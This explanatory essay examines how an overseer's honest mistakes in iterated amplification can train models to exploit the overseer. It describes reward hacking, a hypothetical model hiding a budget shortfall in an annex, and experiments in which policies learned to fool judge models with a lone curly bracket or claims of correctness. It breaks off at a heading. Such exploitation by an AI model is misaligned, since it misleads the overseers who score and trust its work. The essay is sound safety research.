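# How an Overseer's Mistaken Judgments Can Train Models to Exploit the Overseer

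## Iterated amplification, and the difference between benign and malign failure

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that people can't check on their own. Any training method needs some way to score or correct what a model does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents iterated amplification as a way to train models on tasks where this is missing. A short program can determine who won a game of Go, and people can supply the right labels for photographs. Nobody can provide a similar check for economic policy or the security of a large computer network, because one person can't take in all the material and the real results arrive years later.

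Developers then tend to use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually correlates with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give user satisfaction as an example, and warn that an agent that maximises it may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. They propose instead that the person judging the model get help from copies of it. Together, the person and the copies should judge better than the person alone, so they can give a useful training signal on harder tasks. The model improves by learning from that signal, and copies of the improved model then make the next team more capable.

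That team will still make honest mistakes, which arguably do more harm than they first appear to, because training may reward outputs that exploit them. A model trained this way may learn to manipulate or deceive the people who score it, and the method then puts that model on the team that scores its successor.

### One round of the loop

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a human, H, deciding which of two designs for a city's public transit is better. Alone, H could offer little more than a hunch. In an amplification round, H breaks the question into parts (how useful each design is, what each will cost in total, what could go wrong) and gives each part to a copy of the current model, M. H can divide these parts further. For instance, to estimate construction costs, one copy finds comparable projects and another works out how this project differs from them. H then reads the answers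 and decides how to weigh them.

The weighing involves value judgments, such as which risks the city should accept, and the method depends on H making them. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H puts the pieces together, since there is no outside measure. The hope is that M learns H's values along with the skill.

An overseer is whatever scores a model's outputs during training, whether a person, a model or some combination. H together with the copies of M is an amplified overseer, which Christiano and colleagues write as $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(M)$. It is better than M but slow, since each answer takes several calls to M plus H's attention. So developers train a single fast model to match the amplified overseer, or to score well with it. This step is distillation. The new model replaces M, H begins the next round with better assistants, and the loop repeats:

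$$M_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distil}\left(\mathrm{Amplify}^H(M_n)\right)$$

At first M answers at random and can't help H, so it can only learn to copy the simple answers H gives unaided. Once M has learned those, H can use M to answer slightly harder questions, and M learns these answers too. M's training target keeps changing because H uses M to produce it. The gain in each round can be small. If ten copies of M working together do only 10% better than one copy, M still has something to learn.

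In practice, the "human" in an amplified overseer may be a model trained to imitate one. Christiano and colleagues trained a second model, H′, to predict how H splits questions and combines answers, and used H′ to generate most of the training data. They gathered H's decisions, trained H′, generated answers and trained M in parallel, so the rounds overlapped.

The experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 64 points. M learned them almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls per problem to the expert that split up the questions, while direct training took tens of millions of examples. But the expert was a hand-written program, so the results don't show whether people can break up real tasks this way, as the paper acknowledges. They also can't show how honest human misjudgments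 affect training, because no human did the judging.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised version of iterated amplification. A human answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on without end. Nobody could build this, but it precisely defines the judgment a person would reach with unlimited help from people who think as they do.

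### Two ways to distil

Developers can distil an amplified overseer by imitation, training the new model to predict the amplified overseer's answers to a collected set of questions. The toy experiments worked this way. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls the scheme imitative amplification and notes that it tends towards HCH only in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time.

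The other option is reinforcement learning (RL). The new model proposes its own answers, the amplified overseer scores them, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Christiano and colleagues didn't test this, but they suspected that many important applications would require developers to learn a reward function from the amplified overseer and train the model to maximise it. Hubinger calls a version of this method "approval-based amplification". Its limit is a tree in which humans alternate with models, so it is in general different from HCH, which contains only humans. Each model in the tree maximises the approval of a human who consults an older model.

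People can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had, so a model trained with RL on their approval might produce better work than one that copies them. RL also changes the effect of an overseer's mistakes.

Suppose a city wants a proposal for a new transit line that fits a $2 billion budget, and H, even with help, tends to forget the cost of moving the pipes and cables under the streets. A model trained to imitate H's team learns to omit this cost about as often as the team does. Under RL, the model writes the budgets and H's team scores them. A budget that omits the cost fits the limit more easily, and because nobody on the team notices the omission, it can outscore a complete one. Training could then make the omission far more common than it was in the team's own work.

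So the argument applies mainly to RL, which is one reason some researchers prefer imitation. Hubinger warns that approval-based amplification "directly incentivizes M to fool H into approving of it". The argument also partly applies to imitation, because if the copies of M inside the amplified overseer already give misleading answers, a model that imitates the overseer will learn from the conclusions the overseer drew from them.

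Hubinger points out that approval training can still tend towards HCH if the score measures only how close the model's answer is to what the human would have done before seeing it. The distinction seems to depend on whether the model's output can influence the judgment that scores it, not on whether the scheme is described as using "approval".

### Benign and malign failure

This use of "benign" and "malign" comes from Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2018 paper. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) defines a benign agent as one that "optimizes in accordance with our preferences". The definition concerns the agent's aim rather than its results, so a benign system can still cause a disaster through incompetence. Christiano also uses "malign" narrowly, to mean actively optimising for something bad.

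The same distinction applies to single failures. A malign failure is a bad outcome produced by optimisation that works against what the overseer wants. A benign failure is a mistake that doesn't come from optimisation against the overseer or the user.

The line budgeted at $2 billion in the earlier example might really cost $2.3 billion. In a benign failure, the model's estimate is $300 million too low because it prices the tunnels from comparable projects in a city with softer ground. The model lists those projects in its working. Anyone who checks the ground conditions will find the mistake, and nothing in the document makes that check harder.

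In a malign failure, the budget is also $300 million short, but the model knows about the pipes and cables. It lists them in an annex, under work that other bodies will pay for, although no other body has agreed to pay. It does this because the overseer approved budgets laid out this way during training. If the overseer starts reading annexes, further training may well teach the model to move the shortfall somewhere else.

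The two budgets are wrong by the same amount, so the size of the error doesn't show whether a failure is benign or malign. The budgets differ in why the flaw is there and in what happens when someone looks for it.

A failure can also be malign without a scheming model. Training is an optimisation process, and if it kept the annex trick because the trick raised scores, then optimisation was working against what the overseer wanted, even if the model has no concept of a reader. Whether a model also learns to predict what its reader will believe, and writes with that in mind, is a separate question.

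Christiano later decided that "benign" was not quite the right property, and says in *Corrigibility* that his earlier arguments about amplification should have been for corrigibility instead. A corrigible agent, in his broad sense, helps people find out whether they built the right AI and fix any mistakes, keeps them informed about its behaviour, and leaves them in effective control. If such an agent is slightly wrong about what people want, the error matters less, because the agent can still tell that they would want it corrected. The tunnel mistake is compatible with corrigibility, but the annex is not, because it works only while the overseer stays uninformed.

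### The four premises

The argument that an overseer's honest mistakes can produce malign models depends on four claims and uses two technical terms. A systematic error is a misjudgment that the overseer repeats on the same kind of output, so it doesn't average out over many judgments. A policy is the model under training, viewed as a rule that turns inputs into outputs.

1. The amplified overseer keeps some systematic errors. This concerns the amplification step, in which H and the copies of M arrive at a judgment.
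2. Training finds outputs that hit those errors, and rewards them. This concerns the search inside the distillation step, where the new model proposes outputs and the amplified overseer scores them.
3. These rewards favour policies that track what the overseer will believe over policies that do the task. This concerns what distillation produces: the kind of model that comes out, as well as the individual outputs that scored well along the way.
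4. The resulting model enters the next overseer, and amplification does not remove the defect. This concerns the handover, when the new model takes the place of M.

The argument can fail at any of these points, and the outcome depends on which one. If the overseer forgets the pipes but training never finds budgets that exploit this, the city gets a model that overlooks them about as often as the overseer does. If training finds such budgets but goes no further, the result is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what it was meant to reward. This harms the city's finances, but a reminder about the pipes might fix it.

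The third premise makes the problem more general, because a model that has learned what its readers overlook can respond to the reminder by moving the shortfall elsewhere, perhaps to an area where nobody has yet made a mistake. Even then, the harm could be limited to one round if the next overseer noticed the habit and trained it away. The damage builds up over the rounds only if all four premises hold.

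### Why the argument matters to the scheme

Iterated amplification is attractive partly because nobody has to write down human values exactly. The argument for its safety works like a proof by induction. If the first system is benign or corrigible and each round preserves that property, the last model will have it too, however capable it has become. *Corrigibility* describes preserving benignity as an "inductive invariant", and Christiano is optimistic partly because he believes corrigibility survives amplification.

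If the four premises hold, a gap in the overseer's competence leads to a failure of intent in the model, even though an induction of this kind treats competence and intent as separate. In the induction, an overseer who knows too little about tunnels will train a model that is weak on tunnels, which is a benign failure that later rounds can correct. Under the four premises, H means well, the first M is harmless, and nobody has introduced a bad goal, but there are things H's team can't see. Training on the team's judgments then produces a model whose high scores depend on the team continuing to miss them.

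Even with good intentions at the start and a carefully run loop, each overseer would then have to be competent enough, relative to the model it trains, to judge the particular outputs that the training search reaches. A developer might not notice if an overseer wasn't, because a model that exploits its overseer gets a high score, whereas one that honestly falls short tends to produce visibly poor work. Hubinger similarly points out that approval training looks better than it is if ideas that convince at first take a long time to prove worthless.

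Christiano compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine. Small errors push a corrigible system a little way up the side, and it comes back down, provided that it never jumps "to a completely different part of the landscape". According to the argument, RL can cause such a jump from an overseer's honest mistake, even though the mistake looks like a small error from which the system should recover.

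## Which overseer errors training can exploit

The argument's first premise is that the amplified overseer keeps some systematic errors. This premise needs testing. Every overseer makes mistakes, but many of them give a model nothing to exploit, and amplification might remove the ones that do.

### Three kinds of error

H's scoring has random noise if H passes a transit budget one day and fails the same budget another day for reasons unrelated to the budget. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if, among equally correct outputs, it depends on neither the question nor the output. A model can't learn to trigger such an error, because no output is more likely to cause it than another equally correct one.

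Systematic errors depend on what the model writes. Some concern things that H can see. For example, H might overrate budgets with many detailed tables, even though the tables show the weak figures. A reminder could fix this, or a rule that H must check the figures before looking at the layout.

A blind spot is a kind of bad output that the overseer reliably accepts because it can't see or work out what is wrong. For example, H could read the budget ten times and still approve it, because the budget leaves out the cost of the pipes and cables and H doesn't know to look for it. To catch the error, H needs a fact or skill that more attention won't supply.

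An overseer's blind spot and a bias about things the overseer can see can look the same from outside, because both produce the same wrong verdict on the same kind of output. But they need different fixes, and amplification is more likely to help with some of these errors than with others.

### Why the kind of error matters more than the rate

Two hypothetical judge models each play the overseer by accepting or rejecting answers. The noisy judge flips 30% of its verdicts at random, so it accepts 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The other judge has a blind spot, one kind of wrong answer that it always accepts, and makes no other mistakes. Before training, this kind makes up 3% of the answers from the model being trained, so the judge is right 97% of the time at the start.

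Now take a hard question that the model gets right in 20% of honest attempts, and suppose that its honest failures are of the ordinary kind. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the average rewards are:

| What the model does | Noisy judge | Judge with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Gives a wrong answer of the overlooked kind | 0.30 | 1.00 |

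Under the noisy judge, the honest attempt earns 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, which is still more than a bluff earns. Under the more accurate judge, the bluff earns five times as much as the honest attempt. The judge's accuracy will also fall as training moves the model towards the bluff, even though the judge stays the same. Once half of the model's answers are the kind the judge overlooks, the judge is wrong half the time.

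Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the mathematics of random errors for GRPO, a common RL method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their result depends on the difference between two rates,

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers wrongly, then

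$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything apart from $J$ is positive, so the model improves when $J$ is positive, learns nothing when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative. The noisy judge has a $J$ of 0.4, so in this mathematical model wrong answers still disappear, but more slowly than under a perfect judge.

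This calculation treats all wrong answers alike, which makes the judge with a blind spot look excellent. If half of the model's first answers are correct, that judge has a $J$ of 0.94. But its false-positive rate for the kind of wrong answer it overlooks is 100%, so $J$ for that kind is zero. The judge rewards those wrong answers as often as correct ones, so training will tend to favor whichever is easier for the model to produce.

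Experiments mostly fit the theory. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of RL with automatic checkers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one of the studies, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when researchers flipped 30%, even though the theory predicts that flipped rewards, like the noisy judge described above, only slow learning.

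Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors to a perfect checker for decimal sums. One version rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first almost nothing earned a reward. This slowed training but didn't stop it. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model confused the language detector by repeating English words. Another version accepted wrong answers close to the right one, and training stalled at a mediocre level. When the researchers narrowed the accepted range to one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because the reward kept pushing their answers toward that side.

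Premise 1 is therefore mainly about the overseer wrongly accepting bad work. Wrongly rejecting good work mostly withholds reward, but it can also shape a model. If H always marks down budgets that give a range of possible costs, the model will learn to give one confident figure.

### The dispute over biased ratings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, makes a much stronger claim about raters in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He writes in item 20 that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that learns to predict ratings will learn these errors too, because it can't predict the ratings as well without them. Yudkowsky argues that if a system perfectly learned and perfectly maximised what raters reward, the raters would die.

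In a fictional dialogue, Zack Davis raised the objection that neural networks can learn well from data in which most of the labels are unreliable, so biased ratings might only make a model slightly worse.

The evidence for this comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), in which Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The best network still identified over 90% of new digits. This was possible because a random label is sometimes right by chance. About 11 labels in every 101 were correct, and the other 90 were spread over nine wrong digits, about 10 each, so the correct label was still slightly more common than any single wrong one. The wrong labels roughly cancelled out, and with enough data the network could learn from the small signal that remained.

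Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved a version of this in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022). If there are $K$ possible labels and every wrong label is equally likely, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows, as long as the probability of a wrong label is below $(K-1)/K$. For ten digits the limit is 90%, the point where the correct label stops being the most common.

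Rolnick and colleagues also tried biased noise, in which some wrong labels were more common than others. The networks still performed well until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one. This limit matters for Davis's objection because in a blind spot the overseer gives the wrong verdict nearly every time. The most common label is then the wrong one, and more data trains the network to predict it with more confidence.

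The experiments also leave out two features of an overseer in RL. The noise could depend on which digit an image showed but not on the image itself, so there was no equivalent of an overseer who approves anything with a neat annex. Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assumed that a random process, not an adversary, produced the bad labels, and their networks had no influence over which images they saw.

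Davis's side has some better evidence from RL. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the correct answers to some training questions with the model's own most common wrong answers. Although these errors are far from random, Qwen models still did well on new questions after training on almost completely corrupted data. Llama models tended to earn high rewards but generalise poorly. In a similar study covered by Gupta and Joshi, such wrong answers lowered scores on five mathematics benchmarks by an average of 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data, and 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

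Systematic errors can do only modest damage if they are fixed in advance and tied to particular questions. Gupta and Joshi class these among the errors that a policy can't turn into a reward. They also warn that of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and that one Qwen model seems to have been trained on a popular benchmark's problems. It therefore isn't clear how far the reassuring results extend.

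### Fixed ratings and optimised outputs

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre tells John Wentworth that he has trouble seeing why Yudkowsky's item 20 should be fatal. Tyre distinguishes two ways of collecting ratings. If people rate a fixed set of outcomes, perhaps from fiction or news reports, nothing selects for outputs that look better than they are. If they rate whatever the AI produces, training reinforces every misrepresentation they miss and discourages every one they catch.

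Tyre then notices that the fixed set of ratings only moves the problem from the person to the reward model. Developers would train the reward model on those ratings to predict the score a person would give, then train the AI against it. The AI can search for outputs that the reward model overrates, just as it could with a person.

Wentworth thinks "bias" is a misleading word here because it suggests ratings that are nearly right. In his view, a reward model that is slightly wrong everywhere would be fine, but one that is badly wrong in some region causes trouble when optimisation moves the AI into that region. He describes Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it, as a problem of generalisation rather than approximation. Tyre wasn't fully convinced. He had once tried to maximise the number of pages he read per day and drifted towards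 light books, which seems like an ordinary case of a measure that fits its target imperfectly.

For an overseer in RL, the two descriptions are nearly equivalent. If the overseer has a 100% false-positive rate on one rare kind of budget, its average error is small even though its error on those budgets is large, and training can make those budgets common.

Even so, optimising an imperfect rating doesn't always ruin the result. One commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* writes the rating as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is real value and $X$ is error, and cites theorems proved with Drake Thomas. If $V$ has heavier tails than $X$, meaning that extreme real value is easier to reach than extreme error, then even unlimited selection for $U$ raises $V$. But the commenter concedes that the analysis depends heavily on $V$ and $X$ being independent. They aren't independent when one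 decision, such as omitting the pipes, both makes the budget worse and inflates its rating.

Yudkowsky's claim is also conditional, as Wentworth points out. It is about a system that optimises hard for ratings, and it leaves open whether training would produce one. Premise 1 is much weaker than item 20. It requires only that the overseer sometimes accepts outputs it should reject, and that some of these errors depend on what the model writes. This is hard to deny for an unaided human, so the dispute is about whether it stays true after amplification.

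### Where an amplified overseer's errors come from

Some of the errors come from H, who still decides what to ask and how to weigh the answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. Repeating a judgment and taking the majority verdict helps only with random errors. If an overseer is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority verdict of 25 tries will be right about 98% of the time. But if the overseer doesn't know about the pipes, all 25 tries will miss them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* likewise says that a procedure that consults a human many times can average out noise by sampling enough answers, but also needs to be robust to systematic error.

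The copies of M add errors of their own. They share the same weights and training data, so when one copy misjudges soft ground, the others probably will too, and so may the model under training. Agreement among ten copies is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent engineers. Using different models may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading judge models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that the outputs of AI systems doing safety research may be more correlated than those of human researchers.

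Errors can also come from the way H splits a question. Suppose H divides the cost of the new line into tunnels, stations, trains and land. Even if every copy priced its part perfectly, the total would omit the pipes and cables, because they belong to none of the four. Wei Dai compared this kind of work to programming. Whoever breaks a task into subtasks can make a mistake, just as a programmer can combine working functions into a faulty program. He was replying to Christiano's hope that security amplification would make the overseer harder to exploit, and he worried that the splitting itself would introduce flaws.

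A bad way of splitting up a task is more dangerous than a single mistake, because H is likely to reuse it. If H prices every line under the same four headings, the same omission affects every budget. A model trained to stand in for H, like H′ in the 2018 experiments, could make that habit a fixed part of the overseer.

Important facts can also be lost when H combines the copies' answers. One copy might report that the tunnels will cost $900 million, assuming the contractor can close two main roads for a year. Another might estimate the effect on local shops, assuming the roads stay open. If H receives only the two figures, the plan looks cheap and harmless, although no single version of it is both. Neither copy made a mistake, and H had no chance to notice the conflict. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes the same danger in research, where people could combine correct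 findings into an overconfident assessment of safety.

Iterated amplification handles a hard question by splitting it up, which is awkward because the splitting creates these last two sources of error. An expert who planned the whole line alone might have remembered the pipes, or noticed that the shops and the tunnels depended on the same roads. Amplification can therefore introduce new blind spots even as it removes some that H already had.

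### Whether amplification shrinks errors fast enough

The best argument against premise 1 is that, although all of these sources of error exist, amplification shrinks the errors before training can exploit them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the idea behind these methods as reducing harder problems to easier ones where people can rely on human judgment. H can also ask for several different ways to split a question, have one copy look for costs that another left out, and check a budget for far longer than the model took to write it.

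In iterated amplification, the overseer also comes fairly close to knowing everything the AI knows, since it contains copies of the previous model and the new model should be only slightly more capable. Tyre suggested that raters might not need to be omniscient if they knew everything the AI knows, and Wentworth replied "maybe". Training could still select plans whose bad effects the AI never thinks about, and raters would then find no sign of those effects in its thoughts.

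Training can favor honest attempts even if the overseer makes some mistakes. In the table above, an honest attempt earned 0.20 from the judge with a blind spot, so a bluff earns more only while the judge accepts more than 20% of bluffs. If each round of amplification halved the share of bluffs accepted, a bluff that always worked at first would earn less than an honest attempt after three rounds. But on a question where honest attempts succeed 2% of the time, the judge would have to accept fewer than 2% of bluffs, and the method is meant for increasingly difficult questions.

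The improvement would also have to cover every kind of bad output that training can reach. If amplification removed 99 of 100 equally common blind spots, the overseer's average error would fall by 99%, but a model could still earn just as much reward by exploiting the one that remained. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that optimisation will concentrate an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, so average error is probably the wrong measure to track.

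Additional checks would also need to fail independently. If ten independent checks each miss a flaw half the time, all ten will miss it in about one budget in a thousand. But ten copies of an overseer that doesn't know about the pipes will all miss them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* casts doubt on existing methods because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

Finally, the overseer would have to keep up with the model. During distillation, a model may make many thousands of attempts against an overseer that doesn't change. Developers can shorten this period by updating both together, as Christiano and colleagues did in their toy experiments, but the model improves as well. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

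An amplified overseer seems very likely to keep some systematic errors. It is much less certain that it accepts any kind of bad output often enough for producing that output to earn more reward than honest work. To find out, developers would have to measure acceptance separately for each kind of bad output, using what the model produces late in training. This is difficult for blind spots in particular, because whoever does the measuring has to know about the flaws the overseer misses.

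## How training finds an overseer's errors

The second premise is that training finds and rewards outputs that the overseer mistakenly rates highly. Once the model produces such an output, the reward follows almost automatically. Whether the model produces them often enough for training to make them common is less certain, and depends as much on the model as on the overseer.

### Why training reinforces error and quality alike

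As before, split the overseer's score for an output $y$ into real quality and error, $U(y) = V(y) + X(y)$. RL changes the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi$ to raise the average score. The standard policy-gradient formula gives the direction of that change:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[U] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[V(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[X(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\right].$$

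The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)$ is the change to the parameters that would make $y$ more likely, and the score sets how much of that change to apply. The two terms have the same form, and the training algorithm receives only the sum. A point that a budget gets because H's team forgot the pipes therefore changes the model exactly as much as a point it gets for a better route.

Only systematic errors that favor some outputs over others matter in the second term. Random noise averages out, and overrating every output by the same amount gives none of them an advantage.

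An error can also go unrewarded because the model never triggers it. In the simplest case, the policy chooses from a fixed list of outputs and has one adjustable weight for each. The expected push on the weight for $y$ is then

$$\pi(y)\left(U(y) - \bar{U}\right),$$

where $\bar{U}$ is the policy's current average score. A budget that omits the pipes gains ground only if the model sometimes writes one, and only if it beats the model's average budget. If the model never tries the omission, training can't reinforce it, even if H's team would approve it every time.

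### How far an exploit spreads

Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting policy $\pi_0$. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is large when the new policy often produces outputs that the old one rarely did, and multiply it by a constant $\beta$. The policy that best balances score against this penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{U(y)/\beta}.$$

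A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. In an invented example, $\beta = 0.1$ and an overseer gives 1 to a correct answer, 0.9 to an exploit and 0 to a plainly wrong answer.

| Output | Easier question, before | Easier question, after | Harder question, before | Harder question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 96.4% | 0.1% | 21% |
| Exploit | 1% | 3.5% | 1% | 78% |
| Plainly wrong | 89% | under 0.1% | 98.9% | 1% |

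The overseer and its error are the same for both questions. Training multiplies the weight of correct answers by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the weight of exploits by $e^{9}$, about 8,100, so the ratio of correct answers to exploits grows by a factor of about 2.7. Correct answers stay more common than exploits if they start out ten times as common, but they don't catch up if they start out ten times as rare.

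Stronger optimisation would reduce the exploit here. With $\beta = 0.02$, the advantage of correct answers grows to a factor of about 150, and the exploit ends at around 6% on the harder question. With unlimited optimisation, it disappears. An exploit can persist in that limit only if the overseer scores it at least as high as the best honest output the model can produce. If the two tie, they keep their starting ratio, so the exploit would end at 91% on the harder question.

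This is less reassuring on hard tasks, where the best honest output the model can produce may score badly. If no workable transit line fits the $2 billion limit, every honest budget fails, and a budget that omits the pipes only has to score higher than those.

The formula also describes the end result of ideal training, which weighs every output, however rare, whereas real training uses only a sample of outputs. On the harder question, a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer less than 1% of the time and an exploit about 8% of the time. The exploit may therefore come to dominate the model's outputs before the model produces many correct answers.

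### Too much optimisation, and sudden jumps

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that when a policy optimises against a learned reward model, real quality first rises along with the predicted score, then falls as optimisation continues. This pattern is known as overoptimisation, and it lessened smoothly as the reward model got larger.

*Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* describes a similar rise and fall without any training of the policy. The experiment sampled $n$ solutions to a problem, used a weak classifier to pick the one it rated highest, and checked whether the answer was right. As $n$ grew, accuracy often went up and then down. When $n$ is small, selection mostly removes bad solutions that the classifier can recognise, but as $n$ grows, it increasingly favours solutions that the classifier overrates. Search alone is therefore enough to find an evaluator's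 errors.

A small change in the scores could also cause a large change in behaviour. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that if no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the value of each possible action changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Values therefore change smoothly. But if two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either one the only best action, and the optimal policy jumps to it. Where a single action remains best, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward.

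Blind spots create ties of this kind. Suppose a line costs $1.8 billion including the pipes, which is within the limit. H's team gives the budget the same score whether or not it lists the pipes. The developers then add a tiny bonus for short documents. The shorter budget now scores higher, so an ideal optimiser would always omit the pipes, even though the bonus had nothing to do with them.

Xu's theorem is about optimal policies, and real training may stop well short of one. The KL penalty also makes the exploit's share change gradually as its score rises. In the illustration above, suppose that score rises from 0.99 to 1.01. With unlimited optimisation, the exploit's share jumps from 0% to 100%, but with $\beta = 0.1$ on the easier question, it rises only from about 8% to about 10%.

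### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

If the push on an output depends on how often the model produces it and how well it scores, then it should be possible to say in advance which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the starting policy produces a pattern} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}.$$

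Multiplying this by the number of responses in each training step gives the number of times per step that the pattern will earn a reward at the start of training.

The policy was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge model compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward. Some judges still accepted a lone curly bracket, the words "Thought process:", or a mere claim that the answer was correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns and used a separate program to record which accepted answers were wrong.

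Before any planting, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses matched a pattern, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded the patterns far too rarely for any to spread. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by first fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with examples of each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them. They changed which pattern got which percentage from run to run, so that how often the policy produced a pattern did not depend on how readily the judge accepted it. Altogether, the planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data.

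Across 36 main runs with seven judges, the policy came to exploit the judge in 12. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of how often the policy produced a pattern and how readily the judge accepted it. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6 runs and the one the policy produced most often in only 2, and in 5 runs it was neither.

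In a smaller follow-up, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. In one run, the policy appealed to its own "advanced algorithms" in about 2.1% of responses, and the judge accepted this on 61% of problems. It made a vague claim of proof in about 0.6% of responses, and the judge accepted that on 90%. Multiplying these rates by the 256 responses per step gives an expected 3.3 rewards per step for the first pattern and about 1.4 for the second. The first took hold by step 60. The researchers used exposure to predict which pattern would win, recorded each prediction before training, and were right in all six runs of this kind.

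Exposure is only modestly better than the judge's acceptance rate at the broader task of separating patterns that the policy exploits from patterns that it doesn't. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974 in the 24 core runs and the acceptance rate alone scored 0.937, so a developer who knew only what the judge accepts would already have a good list of patterns the policy might exploit. The judge's overall accuracy scored 0.379, worse than guessing.

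Two of the judges show why overall accuracy misleads. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned one of them, a verifier, from the other. The verifier was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%. But it had a blind spot, like the judge in the earlier calculation, and accepted the curly bracket on 63% of problems, while the original model accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in one.

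### Hard questions and blocked exploits

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, meaning those that the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. It occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that combined hard problems with planted patterns, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. The judges accepted planted patterns at the same rate, 14.7%, on hard and easy problems.

The difference lies in how GRPO weighs a reward. It divides each answer's lead over the group's average by the spread of the rewards, so in a group of eight where the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers, an accepted answer gets a weight of

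$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

When honest attempts mostly fail, $q$ is small and an accepted exploit stands out. In the early steps, the judges accepted around a fifth of all answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, which made each accepted exploit worth about 2.6 times as much on hard problems. The two sets of problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap, but its direction matches the KL illustration.

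Lyu and colleagues also tried blocking a known exploit by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, which changed nothing because the policy had been exploiting a different one. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited, and the policy exploited another one instead. Exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later than before, in runs of 300 steps.

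Exposure correctly predicted the new winner in three of these four runs. It failed in the fourth because the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the policy's answers 26% of the time on average, so switching to the pattern would have raised acceptance by only 4 percentage points. This difference is the $U(y) - \bar{U}$ in the earlier formula, and a version of exposure that subtracts the average did slightly better across the core runs.

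The average also changes during training. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the average acceptance approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can still become more common. In six runs, a second exploit took over, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Exposure at the start predicts where exploitation begins, but if the policy keeps sampling alternatives, later training tends to replace the first exploit with one that works more reliably.

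### Wrong answers that read like right ones

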